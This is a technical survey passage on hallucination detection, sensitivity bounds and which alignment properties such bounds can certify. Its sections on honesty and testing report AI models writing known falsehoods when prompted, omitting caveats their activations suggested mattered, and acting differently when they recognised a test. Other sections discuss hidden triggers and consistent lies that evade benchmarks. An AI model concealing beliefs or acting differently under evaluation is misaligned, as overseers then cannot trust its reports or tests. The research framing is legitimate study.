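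The gradient can change much more than the output. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½·h·w², where w is the distance of one weight from its best value and h is the curvature, so the gradient is h·w. If h is 1 for the flat minimum and 100 for the sharp one, moving the weight by 0.01 from its best value lowers the probability of the answer from 100% to 99.995% in the flat case and to 99.5% in the sharp case. Both outputs look stable, but the gradient is 0.01 in the flat case and 1 in the sharp case, a hundredfold difference.

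Liew and colleagues disturb the input instead of the weights, because a small change in what enters a linear layer has the same effect on its output as a suitable change in its weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate an answer and pick out the named person, place or thing in it, so that filler words don't affect the result.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question.
3. Calculate the gradient for the last transformer block with and without the noise, and compare the two.

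The warning score is

S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where g is the gradient without noise, g′ is the gradient with noise, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way. The second factor depends only on direction, which can change completely even when both gradients are tiny. For example, (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart but lie at right angles.

To test this on errors the model repeats, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers largely agreed. The table compares AUROC on these questions. TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions are standard question sets. The last column gives the best of the six other methods compared.

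| Model and questions | Gradient score | Semantic entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 |

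The gradient score performed best in every comparison, by more than ten percentage points on SQuAD but by one point or less in two of the others. Even with an AUROC of 0.782, it ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen false one 22% of the time.

If every answer on these questions had been consistent, semantic entropy would have been zero throughout and its AUROC exactly 0.5. The measured AUROCs were higher, so some wrong answers varied from sample to sample.

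### Does the score measure sharpness?

The most direct evidence for the theory comes from 50 true answers and 50 stubborn errors by Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, all with a probability above 80%. Liew and colleagues calculated the largest curvature of the loss for each answer. On average, it was 2.5 times higher for the errors, and its correlation with the gradient score was 0.855.

But differences in confidence could explain this result. For a choice between two answers whose scores are linear in the weights, curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer given. This product is 0.048 when p is 95% and 0.120 when p is 86%, a ratio of 2.5. If the true answers had somewhat higher probabilities than the errors, the same gap could appear without any other difference between them. The length of g is proportional to 1 − p in this case, so confidence could also account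 for part of the correlation. Comparing true and false answers with equal probabilities would help to show whether truth makes a difference beyond confidence.

The theorem behind the method also fits the score poorly. It assumes that the gradient without noise is zero, but the score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so every answer would score zero. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gradient after noise, proportional to the curvature. A flat minimum therefore guarantees a small gradient, but the theorem allows a small gradient at a sharp minimum too.

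The approximations in the proof hold only for small changes. In the main experiments, the noise was 8 times as large as the embeddings for Llama-2, 14 times for Llama-3 and 47 times for Mistral-7B. That much noise obscures most of the question, so these experiments don't show that a stable output can occur with an unstable gradient. The score may instead compare the gradient for the question with the gradient for a nearly meaningless input.

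Liew and colleagues also tested noise a hundredth as large, which is 8% of the embeddings' size for Llama-2 and 14% for Llama-3. Detection worked at least as well, which is better evidence for the theory. Performance for Llama-2 on SQuAD ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 across noise levels, although they describe performance as varying by less than two points.

The results depend on how Liew and colleagues decide which answers are false. Their main tests used BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. With this measure, the gradient score led in all 12 comparisons over the full question sets, which include errors of every kind. When they counted shared words instead, it led in only six. On SQuAD with Llama-2, for example, it reached 0.711, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. They attribute the weaker results to correct paraphrases that share few words with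 the reference. That is plausible for SQuAD, but less so for arithmetic problems, where the gradient score also lost two of three comparisons.

Sharpness may reflect how often a model saw a claim rather than whether the claim is true. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that models often memorise rare facts, which can put those facts in sharp minima and cause false alarms. They consider this caution desirable where mistakes have serious consequences. Popular falsehoods should cause the opposite problem, missed errors, because models see them in many contexts. On TruthfulQA, the gradient score reached only 0.66 to 0.70, but this was the best result in the comparison, so the score does seem to detect some widely repeated errors.

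Nearly all this evidence comes from small models released between 2023 and 2025. The largest model in the wider tests, Qwen-2.5-14B, is far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### Errors that grow as a model writes

Instability may matter more when a model reasons through many steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *HalluGuard* gives an example in which John saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a $12 toy, leaving him with $72. A model turned "four weeks" into "40 days", and this early error made every later step wrong. It multiplied 3 by 40 to get 120 and ended with $108.

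*HalluGuard* represents the meaning of an answer as a vector and splits its error into two parts. If u* is the true answer, u the model's answer and ū the average of the answers it might give, then

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖.

The first, data-driven part is meant to reflect faulty or missing knowledge. The second, reasoning-driven part measures instability. Suppose the true answer is 10 and a model answers 14 or 16 equally often. Its average answer is 15, so the first part is 5 and the second is 1. If the model always answers 15, as when it repeats the same hallucination every time, the second part is zero but the answer is still wrong by 5.

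The paper's bound on the second part grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If each step can multiply a disturbance by 1.1, then 50 steps can multiply it by 117 and 100 steps by nearly 14,000.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning errors are common and unstable. *HalluGuard* attributes 98% of 1,985 wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems to faulty reasoning and about 1% to faulty facts. Liew and colleagues' results suggest that a model often doesn't make the same reasoning mistake every time. In their main tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.90 on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 on SQuAD.

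*HalluGuard* also proposes a detector, which samples ten answers and analyses how the model represents them internally. It outperformed 11 other methods on most tests. For example, with the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, its AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.777 for the next best method.

In the most practical result, using the detector to choose between partial solutions while a model was still writing raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.0% on the mathematics problems and from 55.2% to 71.0% on a set of varied instructions. Much of the gain came from searching through several candidates, since another detector, based on an energy score, reached 78.0% and 68.6% in the same role.

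### Problems with HalluGuard's bound

The split into two parts is sound, because it is just the triangle inequality, but the bounds on the two parts are not.

The bound on the first part assumes that the model's average answer is a projection of the truth, roughly the closest approximation to it that the model can represent. There is no reason to expect this of a model trained on false statements. The assumption already includes the link to the truth that the theorem is supposed to explain.

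The proof of the bound on the second part wrongly treats a probability as a distance. It applies a concentration inequality, which limits how likely a random result is to be more than ε from its average, and then uses that small probability as a factor in the size of the deviation.

A simple counterexample shows that the resulting bound can't be right. Suppose a model ignores the question and picks a birthday at random. Changing the input never affects its output, so its sensitivity is zero at every step. The bound then implies that its answers never differ from their average, but they change almost every time. The bound is wrong because it includes only the variation that comes from sensitivity to the input and leaves out the variation that comes from random sampling.

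The detector doesn't follow from the theory either. Its formula is

det(K) + ln σ − ln κ²,

where K is a matrix built from the sampled answers, σ is the largest sensitivity of any step, and κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the main text, a larger determinant means a smaller error, while a theorem in the appendix gives the opposite relation. The theory also treats both σ and κ as sources of instability, but they enter the formula with opposite signs. Whether a high score means more risk or less, at least one term points the wrong way.

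A further test compares the bound with "actual" risk, but it produced the "actual" values by adding a little noise to the bound's two terms. They would therefore have closely matched the formula whether or not it described real models. The detection results don't depend on the proof and remain useful evidence that a score related to instability can find many errors, but they don't show that the bound explains why.

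### Measuring sensitivity and limiting it

A detector uses differences in stability between answers to find false ones. A sensitivity bound applies the same limit to every answer, so it could make them harder to find.

Suppose a small change to the question typically moves the score of a true answer by 0.1 and that of a false answer by 2. If we train the model to keep these movements to at most 0.1, both scores may end up moving by 0.1. The false answers would still be false, but we could no longer detect them by how much their scores move. Training might instead shrink every movement by a factor of 20, to 0.005 and 0.1, which would preserve their order and therefore the AUROC. The bound allows either outcome because it limits only the maximum movement.

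The effect also depends on the detector. Semantic entropy could still work under even the strictest bound, since the model that picks birthdays at random has L = 0 but rarely gives the same answer twice. A tighter bound is more likely to weaken Liew and colleagues' score. Their upper limit on the gradient after noise is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the last block, so lowering that constant lowers the limit for both true and false answers.

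The experiments by Tan, Simhi, Liew and their colleagues, and those in *HalluGuard*, all used ordinary models without a sensitivity bound, so they can't show which outcome is more likely. Liu and colleagues found that limiting the spectral norms of image classifiers made unfamiliar pictures easier to detect, so a constraint on sensitivity doesn't always weaken a warning sign. The comparison is only partial, because an unfamiliar picture is not the same as a false answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to give more varied answers so that errors are easier to detect, which is roughly the opposite of imposing a bound.

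A direct test would be to train two language models to the same accuracy, one with a sensitivity bound and one without, and compare how well the same detector finds their errors. Equal accuracy would be hard to achieve, since a bound of 10 nearly halved accuracy in Newhouse and colleagues' experiments. A difference that large would change which errors there were to detect.

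## Which properties wanted for alignment can a bound certify?

Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Besides accurate answers, people usually want an aligned language model to give the same answer to a reworded question, refuse harmful requests, keep a correct answer when a user disagrees, report honestly what it takes to be true, and behave the same in use as in testing. Most of these properties concern consistency, so a sensitivity bound seems like a natural way to guarantee them.

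### A test for each property

A sensitivity bound with constant L guarantees that a model's outputs on two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. It can therefore certify only relational properties, which compare outputs on two inputs without reference to the world, and only when the inputs are close enough for L·d to be small. The property must also require the outputs to be similar, because an upper limit on their difference can't guarantee that they differ.

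Suppose inserting, deleting or replacing one word can change the probability of a refusal by at most 5 percentage points. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, it must refuse any version three edits away at least 84% of the time. The bound allows any refusal rate for a version twenty edits away.

A bound on each token has to be much tighter than a bound on the whole reply, because small changes can add up over many tokens. If an edit can shift the next-token probabilities by 0.1 percentage points at every step, it can change the probability that a 200-token reply is a refusal by up to 20 percentage points.

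| Property | What we compare | Distance between inputs | What a bound would prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase consistency | Answers to two wordings of a question | Often ten or more word edits | Very close wordings get nearly the same answer | More distant paraphrases, and whether the answer is right |
| Steady refusal | Replies to a harmful request and an altered version | From one typo to a long cover story | Small edits can't undo a refusal | Long disguises, and harmless requests nearby |
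| Resistance to sycophancy | Answers with and without the user's opinion | The length of the opinion | A short opinion can't move the answer far | Whether the model still accepts good evidence |
| Same behaviour when tested and deployed | Behaviour on a test prompt and a real one | From one cue to an entirely different text | A short cue can't change behaviour abruptly | Prompts that differ throughout, and bad behaviour in both |
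| Honesty | A statement and what the model takes to be true | Usually a whole scenario, when a neutral reply stands in for the belief | Almost nothing at that distance | The same false report in both replies |
| Factual accuracy | An answer and the world | None, since the world is not an input | Nothing | Whether any answer is true |

### Refusals

Refusal is one of the properties a bound can certify best. Once a person has judged that a request is harmful and the model is right to refuse it, a certificate extends that refusal to versions with typos or small rewordings, as it would any other checked answer. It doesn't cover an attacker who wraps the request in a long story, because that change falls outside the certified radius.

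Harmless requests can also lie inside the radius. "How do I poison my neighbour?" and "How do I thank my neighbour?" differ by one word, so a model certified to refuse the first under any one-word change must also refuse the second. If a model complies with a harmful request, the same kind of certificate guarantees that it also complies with every variation inside the radius.

Developers therefore have to measure both kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, improved its handling of harmful requests. A tight bound would also limit how much such instructions could help.

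### Sycophancy and stubbornness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of sound judgement. A user can trigger it by challenging an answer without giving any argument or evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues, who found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

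That question contains no evidence, so a bound that kept the answer steady would do little harm. But users often add information as well as pressure. For example, a user asks when a house was built, and the model's score for 1921 is 3 higher than its score for 1912. Each added word can change this margin by at most 0.5. If the user adds "I think it was 1912", those five words lower the margin by at most 2.5, so it stays above zero and the model provably keeps its answer. If the user instead adds "The signed deed says 1912", which is also five words, the model still provably keeps its answer, although it should now change it.

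If the margin starts at 1, the bound would allow the model to reject the opinion and accept the deed, but also to do the opposite. The limit depends on a message's length, not on the strength of its evidence. A 100-word rant could lower the margin by up to 50, while "See the deed" could lower it by at most 1.5.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls the opposite of sycophancy stubbornness, defined as keeping the original answer when the supplied context supports another. A model that ignores everything after the question is never sycophantic but always stubborn. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, a change from a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, a change from a wrong answer to a right one. A bound limits both kinds of change because it doesn't use an answer key, which is needed to distinguish them.

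Recent measurements suggest that models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist better sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added suggested answers to factual questions. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly, and half were correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but the better source raised its adoption rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

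Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts and, in open models, by adjusting internal activations. These changes made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources too. The reductions in sycophancy and in following trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

A low sycophancy rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.04% on an internal test in which a user confidently states a wrong answer, but a model that never deferred to users would score zero. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) similarly points out that a model that concedes less often will accept fewer valid corrections as well as fewer false claims.

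### Training can separate pressure from evidence

The trade-off is avoidable because a model can learn to respond to a message's content. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). When a model's answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. They called a change to a wrong answer "unsupported yielding". When the model's answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right one, and called a correction "rational updating".

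They then trained the models either just to resist pressure or to both resist pressure and update. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. Ideally, yielding falls and updating rises.

| Questions | Yielding, resistance training | Updating, resistance training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
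| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact checking, training the model only to resist pressure reduced useful corrections by more percentage points than it reduced harmful changes. Joint training improved both measures on three of the four sets. It worked less well for some of the other models, especially Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to pressure even before training.

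A uniform bound can't make this distinction, and it can prevent a model from learning it. In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right on previous questions, and the models followed the source more often when that figure was higher. Changing "90%" to "10%" replaces one character. If a bound let each character change how often a model follows the source by at most 5 percentage points, a model that followed the 90% source 80% of the time would have to follow the 10% source at least 75% of the time.

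*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trains models to reject a source described as unreliable even when its message has the same form as one from a reliable source. This requires high sensitivity to a few words and low sensitivity to others. An overall limit on L provides only the low sensitivity.

### Honesty in the MASK benchmark

Honesty as Ren and colleagues measure it in MASK is usually relational, so it passes the first part of the test, but it fails the part about distance.

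Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page gives "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" as an example of a neutral question. If the matching pressure prompt is 150 words long, turning the 11-word question into it takes at least 139 word edits. As with the paraphrase about whales, a certificate with that radius would also cover every other text of up to 139 words. The model would therefore also have to answer "no" when asked whether living giraffes can be found in the zoo.

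A certificate strong enough to guarantee honesty on this pair would therefore make the model useless. A certificate with a smaller radius could show that a typo doesn't change the neutral answer, but it would not cover the pressure prompt.

Direct measurement is more informative, though the results depend heavily on how answers are graded. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that lie rates among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Honesty scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, range from about 42% to 96%.

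These scores count a reply as honest if it is evasive or if the model's neutral answers were too inconsistent to show a belief. Scale Labs puts such replies at about 25% to 35% of responses. If they made up 30% of responses for a model that scored 96%, the model would have stated its belief in only 66% of cases. Inconsistent answers to neutral questions can therefore raise a model's honesty score.

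Honesty rates haven't risen steadily with newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 more readily wrote false claims when a system prompt called for them, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that this claim was false but treated the request as "low-harm".

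Whether such a reply is a lie or a performance depends partly on how lying is defined. SpaceXAI excludes replies in which the model is obviously playing a role, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The Decoder reported rates of 46% to 49% for the earlier Grok 4.1 on MASK. The models may well have improved, but the grading also changed, so we can't tell by how much.

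### Giving the same false answer twice

Even a model with a perfect score on MASK could be dishonest. Suppose a model's internal calculations treat a product as dangerous, but it was trained to call the product safe. It outputs "safe" both when asked neutrally and when asked to write an advertisement. Because the two replies agree, MASK scores the model as honest and records "safe" as its belief.

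The benchmark's separate accuracy score counts that belief as wrong if the answer key says the product is dangerous, but it doesn't distinguish a model that was ignorant from one that concealed what it had worked out. Ren and colleagues checked their method by removing the pressure and asking GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its admissions and denials agreed with their labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This supports the method for lies that appear only under pressure, but a model that conceals something consistently could also deny it afterwards.

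MASK can also catch some consistent lies without needing a neutral answer. In 27% of the private examples, the system prompt contains the facts and encourages the model to give a false account of them, so evaluators can compare the model's statement with those facts.

A sensitivity bound can't help with the remaining cases. If we exchange "yes" and "no" in every reply of an honest model, its Lipschitz constant stays the same, as it did when we swapped the cat and dog scores, and its answers to neutral and pressured prompts still agree. Applying the bound only to the layers after some internal representation doesn't solve this, because those layers could reverse every answer just as smoothly.

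Detecting such a reversal requires evidence about the model's internal state. Anthropic uses a tool that translates internal activations into text, and looks for places where the translation differs from what the model wrote. Among transcripts already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the activations suggested a caveat mattered but the reply omitted it. The translations could be wrong, so they are evidence of concealment but not proof.

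### Tested and deployed

Developers rely on tests before release, so they need a model to behave the same way afterwards. If a real prompt differed from a test prompt only by a short cue, such as the words "this is a test", a tight bound would limit how much the cue could change the model's output. But real conversations usually differ from tests throughout, and a model could recognise a test from its general style.

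Anthropic's investigation found examples where a model's recognition that it was being tested may have affected its behaviour. In one pattern, the model knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse, while its decoded activations suggested that it took the environment to be fake. It may have behaved worse in the test than it would have in a real conversation. A bound on the difference between its behaviour in the two settings wouldn't show which behaviour was better, and a model that behaved in the same bad way in both would satisfy the bound.

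The product people use may also contain more than one network. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stronger safeguards. When a safeguard blocks Fable 5.1, another model, such as Claude Opus 5, may continue the conversation. Anthropic found that these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

Bounding the sensitivity of two networks separately doesn't limit how much behaviour changes when a safeguard switches from one to the other. Suppose one model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time and its replacement refuses it 90% of the time. If a single character decides whether the safeguard activates, that character can change the refusal rate by 9 percentage points, even if both models have L = 0. A certificate for the product would also have to cover the safeguards and the switch between models.

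### Consistent and correct

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether 18 models could get easy questions right every time. For example, models had to count the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

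The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their scores averaged only 86% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four runs, which requires 16 correct answers. One wrong answer in six runs of a question limits the family's score to at most 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs avoid the error.

If errors had been independent and each answer had a 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families would have passed. The actual score was much higher because the errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got right in only some runs.

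GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was consistent even when wrong. On an average question, four runs had a 97.5% chance of all being right, a 2.1% chance of all being wrong, and only a 0.4% chance of being mixed. At a lower reasoning setting, the chance of mixed answers rose to 7.2% but the chance of four wrong answers was the same, so more reasoning made the model more consistent without reducing the errors it made in all four runs.

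Unlike a sensitivity bound, the family score requires an answer key. The variants can also have different right answers, so a model can fail by changing its answer too little. In about 8% of wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a key condition changed.

Success on one question is still an imperfect guide to success on its variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a tester who had tried only the other three would have missed a serious weakness. These error rates are probably higher than for ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed.

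### What a bound would add to testing

The best argument for bounded sensitivity is that it would make each test informative about nearby inputs. If a model answers a question correctly in all of six runs, its error rate on that question could still be as high as 39%, because a model with that error rate has about a 5% chance of six correct answers in a row.

Now suppose it also succeeds in all six runs on each of three variants that have the same right answer. With 24 successes in 24 runs, we can be 95% confident that the average error rate across the four questions is at most about 12%. Without a bound, one question could still have a much higher rate than the others. If a bound proves that the four rates differ by at most 5 percentage points, none of them can be above about 17%.

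A bound would also make hidden triggers harder to build. Without one, a model could behave well on every test and then do something harmful when a particular word appears. If each one-word edit can change the probability of harm by at most 5 points, going from 0% to 90% takes at least 18 edits. Every prompt within eight edits of one that leads to harm 90% of the time would also lead to harm at least half the time. Testers would therefore have many more harmful prompts to find, and could search for them by making small edits and keeping those that raise the probability of harm.

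With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, replacing one word in a 20-word prompt can produce about a million different prompts. But there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts, so even a million tests that each covered a million prompts would reach only a tiny fraction of them. As with photographs, the guarantee would be useful mainly if testers could identify the prompts that matter and test close to them.

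A bound this tight would also stop a model from following instructions. Adding two words turns "Delete the backups" into "Do not delete the backups". If the model carries out the first instruction 99% of the time, a limit of 5 percentage points per word means it must delete the backups at least 89% of the time when told not to.

It therefore makes more sense to bound the effect of particular changes that should never matter, such as a mention of testing or the name of the user's employer. Someone has to choose these changes, just as someone has to choose the synonyms in a certificate for word replacements. If there are only a few, testers can try them all. But inserting any three of 1,000 phrases at three different places in a 20-word prompt gives over a trillion versions. A bound restricted to those insertions could cover all of them without limiting how much the word "not" can change the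 model's response.

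## Which guarantees refer to the truth, and can a bound strengthen them?

Unlike a sensitivity bound, some guarantees refer to correct answers or supporting evidence. These guarantees require something outside the model's weights, such as checked answers, a reliable judge or a trustworthy document.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Each example gets a score that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, commonly 1 minus that probability.

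Suppose we have 99 labelled pictures and want the right label in the set 90% of the time. We take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, every label with a probability of at least 20% is in the set.

The new picture's correct label also has a score, though nobody knows which label is correct. If the picture comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct label is in the set. This argument formally assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely.

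Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for bad models too. The classifier with swapped cat and dog scores kept all its certified radii, but conformal prediction would reveal its errors. The correct labels would have high nonconformity scores on the calibration pictures, so the threshold would rise until most prediction sets contained both labels.

### Removing claims until the rest are correct

For free text, a set of all the possible answers would be far too large to use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, noticed that a vaguer answer can play the same role as a larger set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in Kentucky he was born. Their method therefore makes answers less specific by removing doubtful claims:

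1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have people mark every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
4. With n answers and a permitted error rate α, sort the recorded scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
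5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded scores of 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For α = 20%, we use the eighth score, 0.70, as the threshold. If a new answer has claims scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30, we keep the first two. By the same ranking argument as before, the chance that a new answer has no false claims left after this filtering is at least 80%.

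Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 answers from each of three data sets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in paid workers' labels from earlier studies. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the method removed his date of birth and some award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper and his teaching. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

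The best confidence score came from generating five more answers and counting how many contained the claim. A false claim that the model repeats every time scores as high as a true one. The guarantee still holds, because the calibration answers contain such claims too. But if more than a share α of the calibration answers contain one, the threshold rises to the maximum score and the method removes every claim, leaving an empty answer, which counts as correct.

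*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states that a model can supply the confidence score, but that deciding whether a claim is correct requires a reference answer.

### Limits of the conformal guarantee

The guarantee is an average over questions. If 90% of questions are about famous people and 10% are about obscure people, the overall rate of error-free answers can be 90% even though the rate is 96% for famous people and only 36% for obscure people. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Cherian and colleagues with extending the guarantee in 2024 to separate groups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also proves a version that holds within each group.

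The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, the rate they achieved varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Other successors guarantee something different. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning, where removing one step can leave later steps without support. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims for a set of complete answers that includes at least one correct answer, which the user still has to identify. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as factual only if an automated verifier labels it as supported, so its guarantee is subject to the verifier's mistakes.

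The most serious limit is the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold with labelled output from GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and correctness fell sharply as they replaced a larger share. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate, but many more answers were empty.

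### Repetition and voting

We could also ask the same question many times and have a judge pick out a right answer. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) proves guarantees for this method on tasks with a fixed prompt and a clear right answer. In one of the paper's tests, the small model Qwen3-4B had to find the sixth word of "She wore a bright red striped shirt to the party" and got it right 46% of the time.

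If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all N runs are wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.46 and N = 10, this is about 0.2%. At least one of the ten answers is therefore almost certain to be right, but someone still has to identify which.

Suppose a judge, usually another language model, accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. The method takes the answers that pass a first check, asks for K more votes on each, and keeps those that win a majority. If q is the chance that one vote accepts a wrong answer, the chance that the majority does is at most

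exp(−2K · (½ − q)²),

provided q is below ½ and the votes are independent. With one further vote, about 12% of the answers selected in this example would be wrong. With 17 votes, only 0.5% would be.

Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiments matched the formulas, but their judge was a simulation that took the correct verdict and reversed it at random 25% of the time. Its errors were therefore independent by design.

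Real judges may repeat the same mistake each time they vote on a question. Suppose a judge accepts 25% of wrong answers on average. If the chance is 25% on every question, a majority of 17 votes accepts a wrong answer only 1.2% of the time. But if the judge always accepts the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions and never does on the rest, the error rate stays at 25% however many votes are taken. Voting can also increase the error rate. If each vote has a 60% chance of accepting the wrong answer to a question, a majority of 17 votes accepts it 80% of the time.

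The formulas are correct for a single question if we know p and q for that question, but they fail when we use averages over many questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of being wrong four times in a row was 2.1%. If its errors had been independent and occurred at its average rate, the chance would have been about three in ten million.

Using a different model as the judge should help, since models often differ in the errors they repeat. But the same text can mislead several models at once. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) gave four models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. This reduced how often the conformal sets contained the right answer from 90% to 74%. Averaging the four models' probabilities raised this only to about 76%, because the conversation pushed all of them in the same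 direction.

### How much of the answer came from the document?

Some guarantees refer to evidence instead of truth. Many systems find documents and pass them to a language model, which may ignore them and answer from memory. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from the theory of interactive proofs to put a lower limit on how much the answers depend on the documents. Parcalabescu gives an example in an article of the same title for the company Aleph Alpha.

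A buyer notifies a supplier in writing of a defect found 15 working days earlier. One clause of the contract requires notice within ten working days, and another requires it in writing. A program called Merlin keeps the ten-day clause and hides less relevant text. A second program, Morgana, hides the ten-day clause and leaves the writing requirement visible. The language model, called Arthur, should answer "too late" on Merlin's version and decline to answer on Morgana's, without being told which version it has. To find the sentences that matter, the programs hide each sentence in turn and measure how much Arthur's probability of the correct answer changes.

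The completeness error, c, is how often Arthur fails to answer correctly on Merlin's version. The soundness error, s, is how often Morgana's version leads Arthur to a wrong answer. Precision measures how reliably the text that Merlin keeps indicates the right answer, and it is at least roughly

1 − c − s / (1 − c + s).

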